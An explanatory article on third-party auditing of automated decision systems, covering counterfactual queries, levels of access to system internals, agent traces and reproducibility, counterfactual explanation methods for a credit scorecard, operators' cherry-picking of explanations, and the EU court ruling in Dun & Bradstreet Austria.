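# Third-party auditing of AI decisions: counterfactual tests and access to system internals

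## What an outside auditor asks of a decision system

In a third-party audit of automated decisions, someone who neither built nor runs a decision-making program examines it. Banks use such programs to grant or refuse loans, employers to sort job applications, and public bodies to pick benefit claims for investigation. The people affected usually see only the outcome. The operator is the company or public body that runs the program and controls access to it. The decision function is the rule that turns a case's inputs into an output. Programmers write this rule themselves in some systems, but in many newer ones a training procedure derives it from past cases or large amounts of text.

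In an invented example, a woman asks a bank for a loan of €8,000. She enters a monthly income of €2,400, a rent of €900 and two years in her present job, and the bank's program refuses her. An auditor can ask what the system decided, which the record of the inputs, output and date answers. The auditor can also ask why it refused her, and an answer has to name the factors that produced the refusal. A third question is what the system would have decided if she had entered an income of €2,700. This is a counterfactual query, a question about what the system would have decided if specified inputs had been different.

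Asking why a system made a decision overlaps a good deal with asking what it would have decided if the inputs had been different. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez and Kortz, 2017) surveys the explanations that American law demands of human decision-makers, and finds that people typically want to know whether and how certain inputs affected the outcome. The paper argues that if changing only the applicant's race changes a loan decision, that may be all the explanation the law requires. The bank may still want to find out, for its own reasons, whether bad data or a bad algorithm was responsible.

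An auditor cannot cleanly test the counterfactual query on a human loan officer, because he remembers the first application when he sees the second. He also may not answer candidly. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) stresses that he may not even know what moved him. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023), which presents a tool for putting "would" and "might" questions to a program, points out that no trial can replay a person's thought process, so courts reconstruct it from the facts. With a program, the auditor can change one entry from 2,400 to 2,700, leave the others alone, run the program again and compare the two outputs.

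Reading a program is often no substitute for running it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) explain in *Accountable Algorithms* that the source code for a learned rule shows only how the rule was learned, not the rule itself. A scorecard of a dozen lines is an exception, because anyone can work out its result by hand. Running the program has a weakness too, since the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice only if the auditor queries the same program, in the same configuration, that the public gets. Cen and Alur (2024) omit this condition in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* and so overstate the guarantee. Kroll and colleagues raise a related concern that a person can read a disclosed rule and still wonder whether anyone applied it in her case.

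### Changing an input and changing the world

An auditor can change the salary on an application from €2,400 to €2,700 and leave every other field the same. When an applicant actually gets that raise, other fields usually change too. She may get it by switching employers, which cuts her two years in the job to zero, and the new job may be in a city with higher rents. So the program might accept the edited form and still refuse her when she reapplies with the higher salary. Both results would be correct, because the edited form tests a change in salary alone, while her new application includes everything else that changed with it.

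Doshi-Velez and Kortz write that someone refused a loan because of her income might reasonably expect to get one once her income rises. That expectation holds only if her other inputs stay the same or change in ways that do not affect the decision. To predict the effect of a raise, an auditor needs to know how incomes, jobs and rents change together, which re-running the program cannot show.

Protected traits are harder to test. If the auditor changes the sex field on a form from F to M and gets the same refusal, the field made no difference for that applicant, with everything else fixed. But sex may still have shaped the decision through a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected trait such as sex or ethnic origin. Doshi-Velez and Kortz give the example of shopping patterns, from which a system can work out age, gender and social position. A history of part-time work could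 also be a proxy. Some of these inputs might have been different if the applicant had been a man, and whether the auditor should change them too depends partly on which influences one considers unfair. A photograph has no field to edit. To test a face-scanning security system for gender bias, the auditor would need a second face that matched the first in everything except gender, and it is not obvious what that face would look like.

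### Who audits, and who may start

Management starts an internal audit, and the organisation's own staff carry it out. An outside firm carries out a contracted audit. The operator can start one by hiring the firm, and so can a customer who wants proof before buying. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), for example, mentions public bodies that may require a check for bias when they procure an AI product. In the strict sense that *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) adopts, a third-party audit involves no contract with the developer. A regulator, newspaper, charity or university researcher may start one without asking permission and, as Cen and Alur observe, sometimes without giving notice.

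That freedom comes with limited access and occasionally a lawsuit. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), an article on the researcher Deb Raji's plan to protect outside auditors, some companies have invoked anti-hacking laws or filed civil suits to stop outsiders from gathering data.

Papers differ on what counts as a third-party audit. *Outsider Oversight* says that work by journalists and academics does not conventionally count as an audit, while Cen and Alur include journalists and non-profits among third-party auditors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "third-party" for independent experts who receive deep access to confidential information inside AI companies. Companies now usually grant such access by individual contract. In its broad sense, the term covers anyone who examines a system and neither built nor operates it, which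 includes all of these people. This sense suits questions of access, because hired and uninvited outsiders can both examine only what they can reach. It leaves open who paid for the audit and who could stop its publication, so those facts have to be established in each case.

### What the auditor can reach

An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. A researcher who submits invented CVs to a hiring program and records the ratings has black-box access, and so does anyone who types a question into ChatGPT.

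White-box access lets an auditor also examine or run a system's internals: the code, the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) and the activations (the intermediate values it computes for a particular input). An auditor who has the weights of a neural network for credit scoring can compute its gradients, which measure how much a slight change in each input would move the score. The gradients point directly to the influential inputs, whereas a black-box auditor would have to test inputs one after another. Grey-box access falls between the two and might, for instance, include the probabilities behind an output.

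Outside-the-box access lets auditors learn how people made and used the system through training data, documents, logs, internal tests and conversations with staff. Cen and Alur describe a case where it would have helped. Around 2017, one of the objectives in Facebook's News Feed gave a "reaction" to a post five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and low-quality news. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider with test accounts might have noticed more angry posts, but would have needed documents or staff to learn about the factor of five and that the company had measured its effects.

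The boundaries between types of access are imprecise. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies source code as outside-the-box access, while Cen and Alur classify it as white-box access. How much access an audit needs is also disputed.

### Policies, traces and running a decision again

The bank's program took in a form and gave one answer. Other systems work in steps: they look something up, read the result and then choose what to do next. The policy of such a system is the rule by which it chooses its next action from its current state. A policy trace is the record of the states the system was in and the actions its policy chose in them. Suppose the bank replaces its program with an agent, meaning a language model that can use tools such as database searches. The same application might leave this trace:

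| Step | State | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The application form | Fetch the credit record | One missed payment |
| 2 | Form and credit record | Request payslips | Income of €2,250, not €2,400 |
| 3 | Form, credit record and payslips | Divide rent plus repayment (€900 + €250) by income | 51%; the bank's limit is 50% |
| 4 | All of the above | Refuse the loan | Case closed |

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, describes the general form of this loop. The state leads to an output, the output to an action, and the action to an observation, which updates the state for the next round.

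The early rows of the trace matter because someone who saw only the last two steps would blame the rent. Rent and repayment would have come to 48% of the income the applicant entered, which is under the limit. If the bank's policy is to request payslips only after finding a missed payment, it would have lent her the money had it found none.

To run the decision again, an auditor needs the inputs, the internal state, the model version and any random seed. Inputs here means everything that reached the system, including the credit record as it stood that day. The internal state includes the conversation so far, stored memories, standing instructions and the list of available tools. The seed matters because a language model usually produces text partly by chance. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a decoder then draws one with a pseudo-random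 number generator, which the seed starts off. Hydari and Iqbal write the step as

*Y* = *D*( *P*(· | *S*), *R* )

where *S* is the state, *P* the model's probabilities given that state, *D* the decoder, *R* the current state of the random generator and *Y* the output. Fix all of these, together with the hardware and software that do the arithmetic, and the same *Y* comes out every time.

A seed alone does not guarantee exact repetition. A live database can still change, and the provider's servers process many users' requests in batches, whose size can slightly alter the arithmetic and therefore the output. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, removed this dependence on batch size in 2025 and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B, but processing speed fell by roughly 61.5%. Exact repetition is therefore possible,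 but whoever runs the servers has to accept the slowdown, and an outsider with black-box access cannot make them do so.

An audit also depends on what records the operator kept. AI systems do not store the basis of their decisions unless someone designs them to, as Doshi-Velez and Kortz warned, and Kleinberg and colleagues wanted the law to require operators to keep every component, including training data. Agents make the problem worse. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, observe that systems rarely preserve the full text in the model's context when it made a decision. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, presents software for experiments on agents that keeps a fuller record. It logs the complete context before each call to the model, every use of a tool and every change to a file. It also logs both the model name the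 researcher requested and the name the provider reported, since one name may refer to different models over time.

When exact repetition isn't possible, the auditor has to repeat each query and compare rates. Suppose a system randomly accepts a given application 90% of the time and refuses it otherwise. Two runs on identical inputs will then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so an auditor who changes one input and runs each version once may mistake noise for an effect. Hagar's design addresses this by changing one component at a time, holding the rest fixed, and running every condition repeatedly.

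Agreement on the final decision can also hide differences in how an agent reached it. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran an agent three times on each of 50 invented data problems. In one configuration, all three runs reached the same decision in 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, a record had a negative trade price and every run ended in "quarantine", but only the first run called the tool that escalates a problem to a human.

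Khatchadourian also warns that replaying a trace with its recorded answers can fail. Once the auditor changes something, the agent may make a request that it did not make the first time, and the trace will have no answer for it. In the loan example, if the auditor deletes the missed payment, the agent might go on to check the applicant's employer, which the trace does not cover. The auditor then needs a simulated environment, or at least a stated rule for unmatched requests.

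### Too many inputs, and a system that changes

A form with ten questions and five possible answers to each allows 9,765,625 different applications. A computer can run a simple scorecard on all of them, so the auditor can report what it does in every case. This isn't feasible for a language model. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of just twenty tokens, and a prompt may contain thousands. The auditor therefore has to choose which inputs to try, and a clean result may mean only that nobody tried an input that fails. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that the results of black-box testing depend on the techniques the evaluator uses.

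An audit can also become outdated, because it examines the system as it was on certain days, and operators retrain models, rewrite instructions and connect new tools. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about the most advanced AI systems may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. The auditor may not learn that anything has changed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list unannounced updates by providers among the things that break reproducibility, and they say the field still lacks a dependable way to prove which version of a model gave an answer.

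## A refused loan and the nearest change that would reverse it

A credit scorecard with three inputs is about as easy a system as an auditor will ever meet, and it stays the same until the bank rewrites it. An invented one might read:

score = 0.04 × income in thousands of euros − 0.5 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at current address

The bank lends to applicants who score 2.0 or more. A woman with an income of €40,000 a year, two missed payments and four years at her address scores 1.6 − 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.0, so the bank refuses her.

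Several changes would have got her the loan. An income of €65,000 would have brought her to exactly 2.0 with the other two entries unchanged. So would a record with no missed payments, or fourteen years at the same address. Each of these is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that operators give people such statements, ideally the one that departs least from the facts. They suggested that a person could use one to understand the decision better, find grounds to contest it, or learn what to change before applying again. None of these uses requires knowing how the model works inside.

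### Finding the nearest approval

When developers train a model, they usually hold the examples fixed and adjust the model's weights until its outputs match the known answers. Wachter and colleagues turn this around. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the example until the output matches the answer they want. The altered application *x′* is the solution of

min over *x′*, max over *λ*:  *λ* · ( *f*(*x′*) − *y′* )² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

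where *x* is the original application, *f* the model's score and *y′* the target score, here 2.0. The squared term measures by how much the altered application misses the target. The term *d* measures how far it has moved from the original. The number *λ* sets how heavily a miss counts compared with a move, and because *λ* may grow without limit, any *x′* that misses the target eventually costs more than one that hits it. In practice one solves the problem for a small *λ*, raises *λ* and solves it again, until the score comes close enough to the target.

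Suppose that removing one missed payment counts as one unit of distance, and that no other change raises the score more per unit of distance. With *λ* = 1, the best answer is to leave the application unchanged. With *λ* = 2, it is one fewer missed payment, for a score of 1.5. With *λ* = 10, it is 1.8 fewer, for a score of 1.9, and with *λ* = 100, it is 1.98 fewer, for a score of 1.99. As *λ* grows, the answer approaches two fewer missed payments. Missed payments come in whole numbers, so somebody has to round the result or restrict the search to integers.

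Everything now depends on *d*. An income in thousands and a count of missed payments have different units, so adding up the raw changes would make little sense. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the median absolute deviation (MAD) of that input and adding up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = sum over inputs *k* of | *x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ | / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures how much an input normally varies. For five applicants with incomes of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 90 thousand, the median is 40, the distances from it are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 50, and the median of those distances, the MAD, is 10. If the richest applicant earned 900 thousand instead of 90, the MAD would still be 10, but the standard deviation would rise sharply.

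With a MAD of €10,000 for income and 1 for missed payments, the €25,000 rise has a distance of 25/10 = 2.5, and the clean payment record has a distance of 2/1 = 2.0. The bank would therefore tell the woman that it would have lent her the money if she had missed no payments. Combining one fewer missed payment with an extra €12,500 would also raise her score to 2.0, but at a larger distance of 1 + 1.25 = 2.25. Reducing missed payments by one MAD adds 0.5 points to her score, while raising income by one MAD adds only 0.4, so using income for any part of the change increases the total distance. This is why the method tends to produce short explanations that change only one or two inputs.

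Now suppose the MAD for income is 15 because the bank computed it over a different group, perhaps applicants nationwide rather than those at one branch. The income change then has a distance of 25/15 = 1.67, which is less than 2.0, so the bank would tell the same woman that her income was too low, even though her application and the scorecard have not changed. If more than half of the applicants in the group have no missed payments, that input's MAD is zero, and the bank would have to substitute a figure of its own to avoid dividing by zero. The explanation therefore depends on a distance that the operator chose.

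The choice of distance measure also changed the answer in experiments by Wachter and colleagues. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and law school entrance test score, then asked what would have to change for the predicted grade to be average. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and a test score of 28. Under Euclidean distance, with no adjustment for units, the nearest counterfactual raised the grade average to an absurd 5.3, barely changed the test score, to 28.9, and changed the student's race to white. Under the MAD distance, it left the grade average at 3.3, raised the test score to 33.5 and again changed the race to white. The student would therefore have received different advice about whether to work on grades or the test score, but both counterfactuals showed that the network's prediction depended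 on race.

The words "without opening the black box" in the title refer to the person who receives the explanation, who doesn't need to see inside the model. Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals with an optimiser that needs the model's gradients, which amounts to white-box access. An auditor with only black-box access has to find counterfactuals by trial and error.

### Which inputs, rather than how far

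Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, assume each input has a replacement value chosen in advance, such as its average, and search only for which inputs to replace. They define an explanation as a set of inputs that changes the decision when all of them are replaced, but not when only some of them are.

Suppose the replacement values for the loan are an income of €55,000, no missed payments and eight years at the address. Replacing the missed payments alone raises the woman's score to 2.0, so "missed payments" is an explanation. Replacing income alone gives 1.6 and replacing years alone gives 1.4, but replacing both gives 2.0, so "income and years at address" is also an explanation, with two inputs instead of one. Such an explanation is often called the smallest set that changes the decision, but it is smallest only in the sense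 that every input in it is needed.

This differs from a ranking of important features, which many explanation tools provide. One popular tool, SHAP, adds the inputs in every possible order (or a sample of the orders), measures how much each input shifts the output when it is added, and reports the average shift as that input's weight. Suppose a card payment is both foreign and at a casino. A bank that flags payments with either feature would have cleared this one only if it had been both domestic and at, say, a supermarket. A bank that flags only payments with both features would have cleared it if either one had changed. SHAP gives each feature a weight of 0.5 at both banks, so the customer can't tell from the weights which rule her bank uses. She could tell from the counterfactuals, which would list the two changes together at the first bank and as separate options at the second.

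Fernández-Loría and colleagues also construct a case in which the feature with the largest weight has no influence on the decision. The score is 22 and the threshold is 1, so removing that feature lowers the score to 2 but leaves it above the threshold. A large weight for the score therefore doesn't show that a feature affected the decision. Computing weights for the decision itself avoids this mistake, but the two card rules still get the same weights, and in another of their examples a feature with a weight of zero can reverse the decision on its own.

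They then tried the approach on 71,938 real loans from Lending Club, a lending platform, with a simulated system that refused credit when the estimated probability of default exceeded 23%. Two refused applicants had the same most important features according to SHAP, but one had six counterfactual explanations and the other had fifteen, and the only explanation they shared was that the loan was too large. These results depended heavily on the replacement values. When the researchers replaced each input with the value they would expect for a similar applicant who got credit, instead of the overall average, each applicant had only one explanation, which was income. Their loans were large compared with the average loan but ordinary for people like them. As with the MAD, someone at the bank has to choose the replacement values, and an auditor should ask who chose them and when.

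### How much one counterfactual can tell an auditor

Unlike the applicant, who wants to know about her own case, an auditor wants to know the rule that applies to everyone. For a linear model such as the scorecard, a single counterfactual can be enough to reveal it, provided distance is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of the squared changes).

The reason is geometric. All the applications that score exactly 2.0 lie on a flat surface in the space of possible applications. The shortest line from the woman's application to that surface meets it at a right angle. Moving along the surface leaves the score unchanged, so the direction at right angles to it is the one in which the score rises fastest, and in that direction each input changes in proportion to its weight. If *w* is the list of weights, then

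*x′* − *x* = *t* · *w*,  with *t* = (2.0 − score of *x*) / (sum of the squared weights)

Here the squared weights add up to 0.0016 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.2616, so *t* is about 3.82. The nearest counterfactual adds 0.153 thousand (€153) to her income, removes 1.911 missed payments and adds 0.382 years at her address. An auditor who sees only these three changes can learn from their ratios that a missed payment counts 12.5 times as much as a thousand euros of income and five times as much as a year at the address. Because *x′* lies on the boundary between refusal and approval, the auditor can also work out the cut-off on the same scale and then predict every decision the scorecard will make.

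This counterfactual is useless as advice, because nobody can have 0.089 missed payments. The MAD version, "no missed payments", is advice she can understand, but the auditor learns much less from it. It shows that missed payments count but not whether the address does.

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) used this geometry in *XAudit* to work out how many queries an auditor needs. Their auditor wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a particular input, meaning that two applications that differ only in that input can get different decisions. Without explanations, the auditor can submit such pairs at random until one pair gets different decisions. If only 1% of pairs would, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. If the model is linear and the explanation gives the nearest counterfactual by Euclidean distance, one query is enough to be certain, because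 the counterfactual changes the input only if the model is sensitive to it.

Other kinds of explanation help the auditor less. One is an "anchor", a region around an application within which the decision always or almost always stays the same. Yadav and colleagues prove that in the worst case anchors don't reduce the number of queries the auditor needs, because an operator can truthfully report a region that adds no information to the decision. But with typical anchors on the Adult data, a standard set of census records, the auditor needed less than half as many queries to learn the model equally well.

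For decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions, the explanation was the path that the application took through the tree. The researchers ran each audit 1,000 times and compared the average number of queries with random testing:

| Data and input under test | Tree depth | Queries with explanations | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (gender) | 9 | 11 | 248 |
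| Adult (gender) | 15 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit card default (sex) | 9 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit card default (sex) | 15 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover (wilderness area) | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| Forest cover (wilderness area) | 15 | 2 | 9 |

On the forest data, the explanations saved only seven queries at the greatest depth because random testing found the influence almost immediately. Explanations help most when an input rarely matters, which is also when an auditor is most likely to miss it. The comparison may somewhat overstate their benefit. The explanation-based audit counts an input as influential once it appears on a path, even though a tree can split on sex and then reach the same decision on both branches. Random testing has to find a pair with different outcomes.

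These savings assume an honest operator. If the operator answers every query from a different model, Yadav and colleagues see no way for the auditor to notice, and suggest that a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries. If the decisions are genuine and only the explanations are false, the auditor can check a counterfactual by submitting it and seeing whether the decision changes. To check that it is the *nearest* one, the auditor can sample applications closer to the original. If one of them also changes the decision, it becomes the new candidate and the auditor samples again within a smaller radius. This takes more queries, and with many inputs it can miss a nearer case. For anchors, the checking takes more queries than an audit without explanations would.

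### Several true explanations and one that the bank picks

The refused woman had three explanations before anyone combined inputs. Wachter and colleagues expected many explanations and proposed giving people several that differ from one another. Their search starts at random points and can end in different places, which provides some variety. *DCFO* (2025), a method for explaining why a program flagged a record as an outlier, divides the space of inputs into regions and accepts at most one counterfactual from each, so that near-duplicates don't take the place of real alternatives.

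The nearest change that would reverse a refusal is useful to an applicant who wants to improve her chances, but it may not help one who suspects discrimination. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) point out that advice for next time has to concern things a person can change, such as income or work experience, while grounds for overturning a decision tend to concern things she can't, such as race, sex or age. One explanation will therefore rarely serve both purposes. Huang and Grote argue that a rejected job applicant should be able to rely on "you would have been hired if you were white" even when the nearest change was another year of experience.

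Ruling out discrimination also requires testing combinations of changes. In one example, changing only an applicant's race or only her sex does not get her an interview, but changing both does. Ten yes-or-no traits give 1,023 possible combinations of changes, so producing a complete set of explanations takes far more work than producing one.

An operator that would rather not mention sex has plenty of room to avoid it. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 whose loan application fails. Five changed versions of her application would succeed:

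| Version that gets the loan | Rank by fewest changes | Rank by scaled Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| €28,000, man | 1 | 2 |
| €30,000, permanent job, aged 35 | 2 | 4 |
| €26,000, permanent job, aged 31 | 3 | 1 |
| €35,000, man, aged 32 | 4 | 3 |
| €30,000, man, permanent job, aged 35 | 5 | 5 |

If the lender prefers explanations with the fewest changes, it should tell her that she would have got the loan if she were a man. But it can look at all five explanations, switch to Euclidean distance, and tell her to find a permanent job and earn another thousand euros. Euclidean distance is a respectable choice, and no one can tell from the explanation that the lender chose it after seeing the alternatives.

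Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor would catch this. They acted as an operator who secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, marital status or family relationship, again on the Adult data, and gave the auditor the code, the model and the random seeds. When the operator claimed to choose by Euclidean distance, the auditor could see that some explanations weren't the nearest available. When the operator claimed to choose by fewest changes, the auditor could find nothing wrong in the first ten cases, because so many explanations tied, but could detect the deception in eight of the first hundred.

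Without the seeds, the auditor is less able to detect deliberate selection, because chance alone produces differences just as large. In 25 of 100 matched comparisons, the runs that barred sensitive inputs gave explanations with fewer changes on average than the runs that allowed them. An auditor who sees only the explanations has practically no way to detect selection. Hinns and colleagues conclude that rules about how operators produce explanations will help more than trying to detect selection afterwards. For the scorecard, that would mean the bank commits to a distance measure and to the group used to calculate the MADs before it refuses anyone.

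Other recent work looks for a better way to choose among counterfactuals. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) rates candidates on several criteria and discards any that another candidate beats or equals on every criterion. It then picks the remaining candidate closest to an imaginary ideal that has the best value on each criterion. The applicant doesn't have to answer a questionnaire about her preferences, but someone must still choose the criteria and put them on a common scale, which leaves the operator with discretion. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) compares five types of counterfactual and finds that they differ greatly in how compact they are. In its running example, one type needs eight explanations where another needs one, but for some decisions no explanation of the compact type exists.

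Even under a fixed and honest rule, counterfactual explanations can fail to reveal that a system uses race, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledged. An explanation that changes someone's race shows that the decision about that person depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. In their law school test, the counterfactuals changed the race of Black students but never that of white students, although the same network had scored them all. They thought large-scale statistics would be better than individual explanations at finding systematic bias.

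### Changes that nobody can make

The search in the law school experiment also returned impossible values. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search produced races of 0.3 and −0.4, and in one case a grade average of 8.4. Wachter and colleagues handled race by running the search twice, once with each permitted value, and keeping the nearer result. In a later experiment on diabetes risk, they also kept inputs within the range seen in the data. These fixes work for a form with a few fields. With images, a search for the nearest change tends to alter scattered pixels in ways that people wouldn't notice and a camera wouldn't produce. Wachter and colleagues say that counterfactuals need more research before they can reliably explain decisions about such data.

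Other changes are possible in principle but useless to the person concerned. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a system that warns a man about his risk of a heart attack and explains that it would not have done so if he were a woman. They let the user attach a cost to each input, so that an infinite cost for sex directs the search towards diet and exercise. This is sensible in a clinic, but in a bank it would remove the explanations that an auditor needs to see. The dishonest operator in the paper by Hinns and colleagues removed such explanations in secret. An auditor should therefore ask for a search without these costs, even if the explanations given to applicants come from a search that uses them.

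The scorecard also shows how large the problem of linked inputs can be. If the refused woman earns the €65,000 by taking a job in another city, her years at the address drop to zero and she scores only 2.6 − 1.0 + 0 = 1.6, so she would need €75,000 instead. The links can also work in her favour. If she stays at her address for five years and one missed payment drops off her record during that time, she scores 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.0 on her old income.

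Huang and Grote report a 2021 argument by Karimi and colleagues that follows from cases like these. A counterfactual gives the inputs that would have led to approval, but not the actions that would produce them. Karimi and colleagues would instead look for the least demanding action, using a causal model to work out what else it would change. Wachter and colleagues had already replied to a version of this objection. They said that an accurate causal model of incomes, careers and addresses is very hard to build and even harder to explain to a customer. It is also the wrong tool for some purposes. If a clerk has typed €40,000 instead of €65,000, correcting the error does not change the applicant's address, and a counterfactual that treats the inputs as separate shows her which entries are worth checking. Wachter and colleagues also note that a counterfactual can change several inputs together,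 such as income and career.

The reply works for people who want to find mistakes or contest a decision, and for auditors, who are asking about the decision function rather than anyone's future. It is weaker for the woman planning her next application. Wachter and colleagues concede that links between inputs may undermine the advice, and suggest that a lender could promise by contract to approve her if she meets the stated terms within a set period. The promise would also protect her if the lender updated the model, which can make an explanation out of date.

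### Auditing APIs and logs of past models

Most of these difficulties shrink if the auditor can query the system directly. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues proposed that operators provide "auditing APIs", software interfaces through which an affected person or a third-party auditor could request counterfactual explanations and perhaps calculate them. They cite the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who had earlier proposed letting consumers enter hypothetical changes to their credit histories and see the effect.

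An auditor can test more if the API accepts altered applications as well as returning explanations. If it only returns explanations, the operator still chooses the distance measure, the replacement values and which of several equally near changes to report. With direct queries, the auditor can change only the sex field, whether or not any distance measure ranks that change as the nearest. The operator's terms of service would have to permit this, as Wachter and colleagues note.

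For a refusal from March, the API must also query the bank's model from that month. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the operator either compute counterfactuals at the moment of each decision, which may take too much computation, or keep "audit logs" that record the state of the model at the time. The logs are more useful to an auditor, who can use the stored model to answer questions nobody thought of in March, not just the one that a stored explanation covers.

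Operators will object that these disclosures expose their trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues thought the danger was small if operators had to provide only a reasonable number of counterfactuals. Yadav and colleagues' result shows that limiting the number can't be the only safeguard, because with a linear scorecard and Euclidean distance, the first answer reveals the whole rule. Short answers based on the MAD would reveal it more slowly.

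Huang and Grote's recent proposal also has a limit, because it would let people test only a certain number of counterfactuals of their own choosing against the model that decided about them. A woman could find out what would have happened if she had ticked "male", but she couldn't work through 1,023 combinations of traits, so a thorough search would fall to an auditor with a larger allowance. Wachter and colleagues left open who should pay for such a service, and on their reading of the EU's data protection law, operators had no legal duty to explain individual decisions.

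## The Dun and Bradstreet Austria ruling and the right to test a decision

In February 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22) that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The case began when an Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month mobile contract to a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had rated her as not creditworthy.

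CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. D&B went to court and argued that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B. D&B had told CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data were given "equal weighting", and the court held that she couldn't work out from this how the score had come about.

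That decision became final, but D&B gave her no further information, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had done enough. CK then sued the city in Vienna's Administrative Court. The judges noticed that the information D&B had sent CK described her credit standing as very good, although the actual assessment had found her unable to pay €10 a month. This suggested that D&B had explained some other result.

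The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information D&B had to give CK. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor (date of birth, address, sex and so on), the formula, the value CK got for each factor, and the intervals within which different entries receive the same value. With these she could have recalculated her score by hand and worked out how any other entry would have changed it. The expert also wanted D&B to give her a list of scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the information was true. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR entitled her to all of this, and what should happen if disclosure would reveal D&B's trade secrets or other people's data.

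### What the Court decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that D&B actually applied to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the system used, and a complicated system doesn't excuse the operator from explaining it. This right exists because the GDPR lets people contest a fully automated decision, which they can't do properly without knowing the reasons for it.

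Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because most people would not understand them. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges "could" accept a simpler explanation, in which D&B told CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, but it is one acceptable form of explanation, not a requirement. The Court also didn't say which changes the operator must report or who chooses them, so a lender can still pick the distance measure that gives the least awkward answer.

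The judgment doesn't prohibit operators from also disclosing the formula, which would help an auditor more than it would help CK. But it quotes official guidelines under which operators don't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

CK got less power to check accuracy than the Vienna court had in mind. If the real profile differs from the one D&B sent her, the company has to explain the difference, and she can demand to see the real one. But the Court gave her no direct way to check whether the explanation is true. The list of other people's scores would go first to an authority or court, which would decide how much of it she may see.

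An operator that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must likewise submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in each case. Austrian law had generally excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule.

### What authorities and courts have done with it

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular to the trade body that represents credit bureaus. The authority said it expected a high standard of information from then on. The information had to concern the individual case, and a general description of the method would probably not suffice. A bureau that claimed trade secrets would have to show them to the authority. Violations could lead to fines.

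The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) applied the ruling that September in a case about KSV1870, an Austrian credit bureau. According to its decision, a man had applied for electricity and gas through an agent in October 2023. The supplier sent him a welcome message and then, within a minute, a refusal on credit grounds. By his account, KSV1870 had reported a risk score of 403, on a scale where lower is better. A later letter from the supplier indicated that it automatically refused anyone with a score of 400 or above.

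He had therefore missed the cut-off by four points, and the obvious question was what change would have brought his score below 400. KSV1870 had told him which variables could enter the score and, for some of them, whether they raised or lowered it, but it regarded the exact calculation as a trade secret. The authority ordered KSV1870 to disclose within four weeks which of his data it had used, on what mathematical and statistical principles, and how much each input mattered to the result, all in terms an average person can follow. That is more than D&B told CK, but the man still could not submit a changed entry and see how the score responded.

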